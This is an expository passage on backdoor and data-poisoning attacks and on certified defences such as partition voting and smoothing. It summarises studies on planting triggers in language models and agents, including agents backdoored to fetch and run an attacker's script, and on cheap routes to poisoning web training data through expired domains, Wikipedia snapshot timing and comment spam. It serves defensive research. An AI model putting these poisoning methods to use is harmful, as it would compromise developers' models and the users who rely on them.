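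Christiano and colleagues considered a defender who must recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. In their setting, as Kaneko summarises it, the attacker directly chooses a backdoored function from a known class. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from random labelled examples, an efficient defence exists. Intuitively, the defender can label ordinary inputs with the suspect model, train a new model on them and flag any input on which the two models disagree. The new model is unlikely to learn a trigger that ordinary inputs almost never contain.

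Christiano and colleagues also proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all functions that reasonably small logic circuits can compute. Their proof assumes one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code does not reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from.

### What an attacker can hide through poisoning

These impossibility results assume that the attacker controls the model or its random numbers. Kaneko proves that an attacker who can only poison the data cannot achieve the same secrecy when the secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels. If 10,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model the rule, a defender with 10,000 such examples of their own can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises the same triggers. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, training cannot install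 it in the victim's model either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under the other rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, multiplied by secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy on this rule, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples.

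The defender in these tests received correctly labelled examples of triggers, which someone who has just downloaded a model would not have. In another experiment, Kaneko used Piccolo, an existing search method, to find likely triggers from the backdoored model itself. The backdoor activated only when a text contained every secret string, and there were up to ten of them. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with correct labels, and with ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact phrase that the backdoor made the model output, which a real defender might not know.

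The theorem does not cover attackers who put information about the secret rule into the training inputs as well as the labels, for example by optimising the poisoned inputs. It applies to reconstructing the rule from examples of triggers, not to discovering that a model has a backdoor.

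## Triggers that the size bound does not cover

A joint guarantee holds only for triggers up to a stated size. The CIFAR-10 certificates that Rose and Oprea published in October 2026 allow an ℓ₂ change of up to 0.5 to the test image and to each poisoned training image. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes all three values by 1, which is an ℓ₂ change of √3 ≈ 1.7, more than three times the limit.

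### Common triggers in numbers

The table shows how large some simple triggers can be on an image of this kind.

| Trigger | Pixels changed | ℓ₂ | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 1 | up to 1.7 | up to 1 |
| 3 × 3 patch | 9 | up to 5.2 | up to 1 |
| 8 × 8 patch | 64 | up to 13.9 | up to 1 |
| 10% blend with another image | 1,024 | up to 5.5 | up to 0.1 |
| 10° rotation | about 45 | about 11.5 | 1 |

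The blend replaces 10% of every value with the matching value from another image. No value can change by more than 0.1, but the changes over the whole image can reach an ℓ₂ size of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5. The last row is for an image whose left half is black and whose right half is white. Rotating it by 10° tilts the dividing line, which flips about 45 pixels between black and white. In an ordinary photograph, a rotation changes nearly every pixel.

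Most of these figures are upper limits, since a white patch changes a pale background very little. But to stay within 0.5, a 3 × 3 patch could change each of its 27 values by only about 0.1. If the second image typically differs from the first by 0.3 per value, the attacker could blend in only 3% of it. Faint patterns not much larger than 0.5 have worked when the attacker poisoned around a tenth of the training set, but ordinary patches and blends can be ten times larger than the bound allows.

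Switching norms would help with the small patch (nine pixels in ℓ₀) or the blend (0.1 in ℓ∞), but not with the rotation.

### Triggers with no fixed size

Attackers have many other patterns to choose from. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) lists triggers that are spread over several places, move, or look different in every image. For some triggers, it isn't clear what number the defender should use as the size.

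A sticker on a stop sign covers more pixels when the camera is closer. If it covers 4 × 4 pixels at one distance, it covers about 8 × 8 at half that distance. This quadruples the number of changed pixels and doubles the largest possible ℓ₂ size from 6.9 to 13.9. The defender has to choose a size bound without knowing how close the camera will come or how the light will change the sticker's colours.

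An image warp moves pixels instead of painting over them, so its ℓ₂ size depends on the image. Suppose the trigger shifts the whole image one pixel to the right, which a person would call a tiny change whatever the image shows. A cloudless sky hardly changes. But if the image consists of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel black. The ℓ₂ size is then √3,072 ≈ 55, the largest possible for an image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1.

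In text, a trigger can be a style of writing. An attacker might rewrite "The film was dull and I left early" as "Lo, the film was dull, and I departed ere its end", which takes five word insertions or replacements. Other sentences in the same style would use different words, so the trigger could involve hundreds of words across a training set. TextGuard, which assigns words to separate models, can certify against a few trigger words but not against a style whose words reach every model.

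A trigger can also be part of an input's meaning, such as rain in a street scene or criticism of a particular company in a review. There is no agreed scale for comparing the size of such changes. For instance, it isn't obvious whether adding rain to a photograph changes it more than turning day into night.

A size limit also has to exclude changes that should alter the label. Adding "not" to "a good film" is a one-word edit that should change a sentiment classifier's output, but a certificate against every one-word edit would require the output to stay the same. Ideally, a limit on semantic size would allow only changes that preserve the correct label, but to identify them the defender would need to know the correct label of every changed input, which is what the classifier is meant to predict.

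### Certificates for rotation, brightness and meaning

Some transformations are easier to certify than other changes with the same norm. A rotation may change thousands of pixel values, but a single number, the angle, describes it. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses this to adapt randomised smoothing. The defender applies the transformation by random amounts, instead of adding noise to every pixel, and takes a vote over the resulting predictions.

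Suppose the attacker can make an image brighter or darker by adding the same amount b to every value. The defender classifies many copies with random brightness changes, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If there are two labels and "cat" gets 90% of the vote, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.1 × 1.28 = 0.128, which here is a limit on b. Adding 0.128 to all 3,072 values is a change with an ℓ₂ size of 7.1. With the same vote, independent noise of the same strength on every value would certify an ℓ₂ size of only 0.128. The brightness certificate covers a change 55 times larger because it protects against one direction of change instead of all of them.

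This works because two brightness changes in a row are equivalent to one larger change, as long as no value gets cut off at black or white. But rotating an image requires estimating new pixel values between the old ones, so rotating it by 10° and then by 5° doesn't give quite the same result as rotating it by 15°. Li and colleagues therefore sample many angles and bound how much the image can change between them. On ImageNet, they certified 30.4% accuracy against rotations of up to 30° in either direction. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) reported significantly higher certified accuracy than an earlier method for geometric transformations.

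Such certificates are needed because ordinary classifiers can fail under simple image changes. Li and colleagues found that random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. But their certificates do not cover poisoning, because they apply only to attackers who change the test image alone.

A defender could try to extend rotation certificates to backdoors through PECAN, which Zhang and colleagues designed to work with any certificate against evasion. The combined guarantee would cover any poisoning within the data budget, even when the attacker also rotates the test image. However, the base models would have to stay accurate under rotation after each was trained on a small share of the data. If the certificate relied on sampling, the guarantee would hold only with high probability. It would not cover an attacker who rotated the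 image and added a sticker.

Changes in weather or facial features have no simple formula like the one for brightness. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes methods that use an image generator, which turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Changing the code might add rain or a smile, and the defender can measure how much the code changed. The paper's own method uses text descriptions to define the changes. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies randomised smoothing to latent codes and to lists of yes-or-no concepts, and reports a "certified semantic radius".

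Measuring changes with a generator or a list of concepts makes the problem precise, but what a certificate covers then depends on which generator or list is used. Two generators may assign different distances to the same change of weather. If a generator cannot produce a particular hat, a certificate over its codes does not cover that hat, even if it looks ordinary to a person.

Some certificates for text cover changes up to a set edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) cites one from 2025. These certificates are better suited to defending against an attacker who inserts a short code word than against one who rewrites whole sentences.

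### When the trigger is an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that every backdoor defence has to assume something about the attack or the data, because a trigger, like any useful natural feature, is a pattern that helps a model predict a label. They demonstrated this by pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and keeping the labels, which were still correct. A model trained on these pictures was more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else.

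Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to poison the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the picture as "tennis ball", and antlers have a similar effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a patch that worked on a model trained on clean data. The patch changed about 22 × 22 pixels, a fifth as many as the planted trigger in the same comparison.

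Suppose two training sets are identical, but in one, photographers happened to take pictures of cats in hats, and in the other, an attacker added the same pictures. A method that sees only the data must treat both sets alike, so it will either discard a natural feature from the first or leave a backdoor in the second. The same argument applies to other natural features.

The case against detecting backdoors without assumptions is convincing, but it has less force against partition voting, which needs no bound on the trigger's size. Partition voting limits the influence of any small group of training examples, natural or planted, though its guarantee covers only changes to the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues object that it still relies on the assumption that a model can do well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. The proof is valid without this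 assumption, but if the assumption is false, few predictions will be both correct and certified. For example, if a model can recognise a rare dog breed only because of five photographs, nobody can certify that prediction against the removal of five photographs.

Defences that are supposed to work without assumptions about the trigger can also rely on them. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say their method, TRIM, makes no assumptions about a trigger's type, shape or location. TRIM repaints parts of an image and checks whether the prediction changes. It ignores regions above a certain area to avoid erasing the main object, so it cannot remove a trigger that fills such a region.

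Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. For a given feature, let g(k) measure how confidently a model gives examples with that feature their training label when k training examples contain it. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of one more such example. If a backdoor works, the trigger's g must be low without poison and high with all of it, so it must rise quickly somewhere in between. This makes the assumption plausible, but it doesn't show that g rises quickly at the k where the method measures it, or that it rises faster there than it does for every natural feature.

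They checked this in eight CIFAR-10 experiments, training 100,000 models for each on random subsets of the data. In seven, a random poisoned image had a higher estimated strength than a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, the figure was only 60.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The attacker in that experiment had poisoned 5% of the training set, so a random half contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and adding one more made no difference. Training each model on 30% of the data instead raised the figure to 99.3%.

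An exact search provably finds the poisoned examples if the proof's assumptions hold by a large enough margin, but it is too slow to run. The faster approximation has no such proof. In all eight experiments, models retrained without the images it flagged as most suspicious labelled 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly.

### Spare capacity to memorise

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask which learning problems allow backdoors at all. They consider triggers of any size, provided the trigger doesn't change the correct label. They find that a backdoor is possible when a model can be right on all ordinary data and still have the capacity to memorise labels for inputs that never appear in ordinary data.

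Take images with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and suppose that x₂ is 0 in every ordinary image. The correct label is positive if x₁ is above 0.5 and negative otherwise. A linear classifier with the score

x₁ − 0.5 + c·x₂

is right on every ordinary image, whatever the value of c. The attacker's trigger sets x₂ to 1. If c is 1, all triggered images get a positive score, and if c is −1, they all get a negative one. Nothing in the clean data determines c, so the attacker can choose it by adding mislabelled images with the trigger.

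Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a class of models can label in any combination while still labelling ordinary data correctly. For backdoors, they count only sets that the allowed triggers can produce. If the capacity is at least one, a successful attack exists, and the number of poisoned examples it needs doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. If the capacity is zero, no attack meets their definition of success.

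In the example, the capacity would be zero if ordinary images contained every combination of x₁ and x₂, because a classifier with the wrong c would then mislabel some of them. For some classes of models, however, the capacity can be above zero even when ordinary data cover the whole input range. If the input is a number between 0 and 1, a model that can switch labels often enough can memorise a false label for one exact value, which random data almost never contain.

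The theorems apply to tasks with two labels in which some available model makes no mistakes, and they assume that the learner may choose any model that makes no errors on the training data. Training a real neural network favours some of these models over others, so spare capacity may not always lead to a backdoor.

Manoj and Blum describe a more selective learner that can resist backdoor attacks. Suppose a linear boundary can separate the clean classes while staying at least a distance γ from every example, and the learner accepts only boundaries that do so. If the trigger's ℓ₂ size is at most γ, a falsely labelled copy with the trigger is too close to its original for a boundary to separate them and stay γ away from both. With enough data, no acceptable boundary will fit the training set, so an attacker limited to triggers of this size cannot exploit the learner's spare capacity unnoticed.

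They extend this idea to learning algorithms that are given a list of possible triggers and can train against the worst of them. With enough data, such an algorithm either produces a robust model or detects that the training set is corrupted. In their MNIST experiment, the training error under the worst small change rose with the share of poisoned images. The algorithm still needs the list of triggers, so Khaddaj and colleagues' argument also applies to this approach.

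Zero capacity also rules out only backdoors that cause no errors at all on ordinary data. The hat trigger falls outside this guarantee, because some ordinary photographs show dogs in hats and the backdoored model labels them as cats. If only one photograph in 10,000 is like this, the model loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, which nobody will notice.

Both arguments support the claim that a defender has to assume some limit, but neither requires that limit to be a norm. It could be a number of training examples or a set of transformations, depending on what the attacker can do.

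### Does a bounded proof make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They write mainly about evasion attacks, but much of their argument also applies to triggers.

One of their objections is that a defender can't tell from the certified radius alone whether anyone has tampered with an input. Wrong predictions can have certificates too, and an input that already carries a trigger may have a large certified radius.

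A certificate can protect much less when the attacker uses a different norm from the defender. On an image with 3,072 values, an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only up to 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009 in ℓ∞, or about two brightness steps out of 255. Rotations can exceed both limits. Even in the right norm, a radius means little without knowledge of the data, since a distance of 2 might include all the other examples in one dataset and none in another.

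Cullen and colleagues' strongest claim is that certificates can make a system less secure. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because an attacker who sees the certified radius knows which region not to search. They also warn of security theatre, where people who hear that a model is "guaranteed" robust may neglect other precautions.

The best reply is that partial protection still helps, because ruling out a class of attacks forces the attacker to use a larger trigger or more poison. Cullen and colleagues accept that an incomplete improvement can help, but expect the false confidence to outweigh the benefit. They offer no measurements of how users respond to certificates, so this remains a prediction. They are also inconsistent about whether certificates measure the effort an attack would take. In their introduction, they reject that idea, but they later call the size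 of the certified region a "reliable proxy" for the attacker's effort.

How well a trigger's size reflects the difficulty of an attack depends on what the norm measures. Li and colleagues point out that someone disguising malware can alter only a limited number of features without breaking the program. Forcing the attacker to change more features therefore makes the attack harder, and an ℓ₀ certificate captures this well because the ℓ₀ norm counts changed features. With photographs, an attacker can exceed an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 by replacing a faint trigger with a bright 3 × 3 patch. The patch is no harder to use unless someone inspects the images, and people may notice a sticker on a stop sign without becoming suspicious.

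## Poison counts, pretrained models and computing cost

These theorems assume limits on the number of training examples the attacker can alter, as well as on the size of the trigger. Recent experiments on large language models give some idea of how many altered examples an attack needs. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web (pretraining). They then train it on smaller, selected collections that teach it to follow instructions (post-training). They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

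### An attack with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack changes with model size. The researchers, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to make efficient use of computing power, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as many tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

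Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A backdoored model should write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

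The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked equally well on both, although the poison was 20 times more diluted in the largest model's training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a small dataset. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But the number needed depends on the training settings. With 1,000 examples, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate by a factor of 16.

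The pretraining experiments tested simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish or switching language, before any realistic post-training. In a small follow-up test, training on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Similar training almost eliminated it in another model. But these examples directly contradicted the backdoor behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know about a backdoor may have no such examples.

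### Backdoors that survive post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it, so the attacker could change what the backdoor did long after training.

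The most successful poison described the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software repair. One trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which could easily occur on that company's computers. When the poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with such a path. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the poison instead imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger, the largest model's rate was 3.2%.

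The other trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks that the attacker had to place in something the agent would read. It worked on 10.5% of prompts at the same poisoning rate. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, it worked on 1.4%.

A poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents here, 2,000 times the 250 used in the gibberish attack. Neither study shows that 250 documents can control a model after realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues do show that clean post-training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, and that larger models were more vulnerable among the sizes they tested.

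With the file-path trigger, the attacker changes only the training data, because the user's own request contains the path. A training-only guarantee would therefore be enough against this attack, however long the path is, provided the number of poisoned documents stays within the budget.

### Getting poison into web data

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that this was cheap for image collections at the time. Many such collections are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a website's domain name has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images.

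The researchers simulated such an attack on their own copy of the data. Replacing 1,000 images while keeping their captions made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also showed that an attacker can predict when Wikipedia will copy each article for its public archive. A false edit made just before the article is copied stays in the archive even if an editor removes it minutes later. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining collection.

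Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the expired-website attack. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets they examined adopted a check that reveals whether an image has changed since it was listed. The researchers also added support for such checks to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no such check.

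A check of this kind doesn't help if the poison is already there when someone compiles the dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments posted on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a large web crawl. To avoid polluting real sites, they inserted their text into stored copies of these pages and ran the usual software for extracting and filtering training data. The inserted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed all the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

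0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to poison 250 documents. Only 3.4% of those pages accept comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 comments, which automated software could easily do.

It is less clear that these 250 documents would be enough, because the inserted comments averaged only 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish attack averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false claims they had planted. When they trained models on comments favouring one company over another, the bias was clear after pretraining. After clean post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while models ten times larger kept less than 15%. Hu and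 colleagues found the opposite trend, although the comments here aimed to change a general preference and used no trigger.

### Certifying against 250 documents

Partition voting needs a lead of two votes for every inserted document, so certifying an answer against 250 inserted documents takes a lead of at least 500. Even if the vote is unanimous, the defender needs at least 500 separate models, each trained on about 1/500 of the data. If the winner typically leads by 60% of the vote, the defender needs 834 models.

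For the largest model in the gibberish experiment, 1/500 of the data is 520 million tokens, enough to train a model with 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training 500 such models takes about 1/500 of the computation needed to train the original. Running all of them takes about as much computation as running the original, because together they also have 13 billion parameters. The obstacle is that each model has only about 1/23 as many parameters as the smallest model in the experiment, and a vote among 500 weak language models doesn't give the abilities of a strong one.

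The table gives the same calculation for the other attacks, assuming a unanimous vote. It counts a replaced image as one change, which is correct if the defender assigns images to models by web address. The images come from LAION-400M.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Models needed | Data per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish trigger | 250 documents | 500 | 520 million tokens |
| Misclassifying a chosen image | 1,000 images | 2,000 | 200,000 images |
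| Malicious command, 1.4% success | 2,500 documents | 5,000 | 20 million tokens |
| Expired websites for $60 | 41,000 images | 82,000 | 5,000 images |
| Malicious command, 92.7% success | 500,000 documents | 1 million | 100,000 tokens |

The last row allows each model about as much text as a single novel.

More training data helps the defender only if the attacker's document count stays fixed. With 6 trillion tokens, each of 500 models could train on 12 billion, as many as the 600-million-parameter models in the gibberish experiment. This agrees with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which predicts that the best defences can tolerate more poison as the training set grows. The finding that 250 documents are enough at every size doesn't contradict the conjecture, because it concerns ordinary training without a defence. But if the attacker can poison a fixed share p of the examples, each model can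 train on at most 1/(2p) examples, however large the collection. For p = 0.01%, that is 5,000. Comments spread over the whole web are closer to a fixed share, since a larger crawl collects more of them.

No defence can certify a model's answer about an obscure fact against 250 insertions or deletions if the fact appears in only 100 documents, even if nobody has tampered with the data. The fact has too few examples, like the dog breed that a model knows from only five photographs.

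The proof probably greatly overstates the damage this attack would do. If the attacker scatters 250 documents at random over 500 parts, each part receives half a document on average. In an ordinary model, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor. If each small model also needed more than 100, the attacker would have to insert over 25,000 documents to corrupt half of them. Putting all 250 in the same part would corrupt only one vote. This reasoning is not a guarantee, though, because Souly and colleagues tested no model smaller than 600 million parameters, and a different kind of poison may need fewer documents.

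A defender could also split the data by website instead of by document. All the pages of a site would then go to the same model, so an attacker who buys an expired site could change only one vote, however many images it hosts. This would not stop an attacker who posts comments on thousands of sites. It would also give all of Wikipedia to a single model.

Whatever unit the defender chooses, no step before the data is split may let one document affect many parts. Developers usually remove duplicates from the whole collection before training. If an attacker posts a copy of an honest page, the software may keep the copy and remove the original, possibly from another part. The defender has to count both changes or remove duplicates separately within each part.

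### What a certificate for fine-tuning leaves out

Most organisations fine-tune a language model that someone else has released instead of pretraining their own. Partition voting is more practical for fine-tuning than for pretraining, because the datasets are smaller and the models have already been trained on the language. To certify against the 90 poisoned examples in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment, a defender would need at least 180 fine-tuned copies. With 100,000 examples, each copy would get about 555, but with 1,000 examples it would get only five or six.

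Such a certificate treats the pretrained model as fixed. If that model already has a backdoor, all 180 copies may inherit it and vote for the attacker's answer, which would then have the largest possible certified radius, 90. The certificate would be valid, because changing up to 90 fine-tuning examples wouldn't alter the answer. The image defences that start from pretrained networks, such as RAB, don't cover backdoors already in those networks either.

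Fine-tuning on clean data may weaken an inherited backdoor without removing it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor that had always worked in the released model still worked 7% to 20% of the time after the developer's fine-tuning, depending on the model's size.

The table shows what a certificate for the fine-tuning data covers.

| What the attacker changes | Covered? |
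|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Yes, up to the poison budget |
| Pretraining data | No |
| The training program or its random numbers | No |
| The finished model's weights | No |
| The user's prompt | Only with a joint guarantee, up to the trigger budget |
| Documents the model looks up when answering | Only with a joint guarantee that counts them as part of the input |

The third and fourth rows matter most when the supplier is the attacker. Such a supplier may be able to plant an undetectable backdoor without poisoning any data, so even a certificate for the pretraining data would not cover it.

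Many developers also train on preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's answers during further training. A single comparison has only two possible outcomes, so a vote among reward models could certify it. But the language model learns from many scores, and changing even one could affect what it writes later. To certify its output, the defender would have to train a separate reward model and language model for each part of the preference data, then let the language models vote.

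Documents that a model looks up are easier to handle because they don't involve training. Suppose a model finds ten passages, answers a question separately from each, and takes the most common answer. Eight passages give 1912 as the date, one gives 1921 and one gives no date. Each passage the attacker adds can replace one that says 1912 with one that says 1921, which cuts the lead of seven by two, so 1912 still wins after three additions. The defender can't raise this limit much without looking up more passages. An attacker who has put 250 documents on the same subject into the database could fill all ten places.

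### Votes on free text

All these vote counts require the models to choose from a fixed list of labels. If 500 language models each write a paragraph, they will probably write 500 different ones with one vote each, so none will have the lead that a certificate requires. TextGuard, which splits texts by word, avoids this problem because it classifies texts instead of writing them.

One solution is for the models to choose each token by majority vote, then all continue from the chosen token. If no attack within the budget can change the first token, the models vote on the second given the same text as they would have had without the attack. The radius of the whole answer is therefore the smallest radius of any token in it.

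Long answers are hard to certify because the radius of the whole answer is the smallest radius among its tokens. Suppose the leads for the first three tokens are 480, 450 and 60 votes, which gives radii of 240, 225 and 30. For the next token, 240 models choose "large", 235 choose "big" and 25 choose other words. The lead is five votes, so the radius of the whole answer falls from 30 to two. Switching from "large" to "big" would do no harm, but the theorem requires exactly the same output.

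The defender could instead sort outputs into a few classes, such as those that contain a dangerous command and those that don't. Hu and colleagues measure their attack this way, by checking whether an output downloads and runs the attacker's script. But a defender who knows what to look for can apply the same check to a single model's output and block the command. Hu and colleagues recommend monitoring an agent's actions before they run, for example by asking a person to approve risky ones. A vote is more useful when the agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as approving a payment, rejecting it or passing it to a person. These actions work like labels, so the theorem applies without changes.

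Differential privacy doesn't need labels, because it limits the effect of poison on the probability of any event, such as a generated text containing the attacker's web address. With strict privacy at ε = 0.01, 250 inserted documents can multiply this probability by at most e^2.5, or about 12. A model trained on clean data would almost never write that address, so even 12 times that probability would be negligible.

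Such strong privacy would also make the model much less useful, because the same limit applies to honest documents. For example, 250 pages about a little-known town could make the model at most 12 times as likely to state the town's name correctly. Weakening the privacy to ε = 0.1 raises the factor to e^25, about 72 billion. Most private training methods also add a constant η to the bound, and this constant accumulates. At ε = 0.1, η would have to be below about one in 700 billion for the bound to limit anything.

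### Training and certification costs

The number of models in an ensemble is a poor guide to how much computation training takes, because some methods train each model on only a small part of the data. The table compares the total number of training examples the models process with the number one ordinary model would process, assuming the same number of passes through the data. After training, the computation needed depends on how many models have to classify each input.

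| Method | Example | Training work | Models per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting | 1,200 parts | 1 | 1,200 |
| Bagging or BagFlip | 1,000 samples of 100 from 60,000 images | 1.7 | 1,000 |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 models, each on 1/50 of the data | 32 | 1,600 |
| RAB | 1,000 models, each on all the data | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Denoising with a diffusion model | 10,000 models, each on all the data | 10,000 | 10,000 |

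The last two methods are practical only when a single training run takes very little compute, as it did for the small image classifiers in the denoising experiments. For a large language model, even 1,000 complete pretraining runs are infeasible. Souly and colleagues describe their experiments, which used 72 models, as the largest on pretraining poisoning up to that time.

Bagging lets each model train on a little more data than partition voting does. If all 1,000 models agree, the formula from Jia and colleagues allows samples of about 1/370 of the data when the attacker alters 250 documents. Partition voting would need at least 1,000 parts if it assigned documents by their content, because an altered document then counts as two changes. But bagging's certificate is only probabilistic, and its samples are still far too small to train a capable language model.

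Calculating the certificate takes computation beyond that used for training. Partition voting only requires counting votes. BagFlip first has to compute a table, and the work grows with d³ + k²d², where d is the number of features and k the number of examples in each sample. Rose and Oprea found a faster calculation for a fixed trigger budget, in which the work grows with k² times the square of that budget. With 784 pixels, samples of 100 and a one-pixel trigger, the first expression is about 6.6 billion and the second is 10,000, though the actual saving also depends on constant factors that these expressions leave out. The faster calculation doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, and Rose and Oprea list the need for thousands of models as a limitation. Their certificates also don't apply to an attacker who adds new documents to the web.

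Certifying a single training run needs no ensemble, but it doesn't yet scale to pretraining. The exact method has handled only small linear models, and the interval method's bounds can widen at every training step. One language model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 6.9 billion parameters and took 143,000 steps to pretrain.
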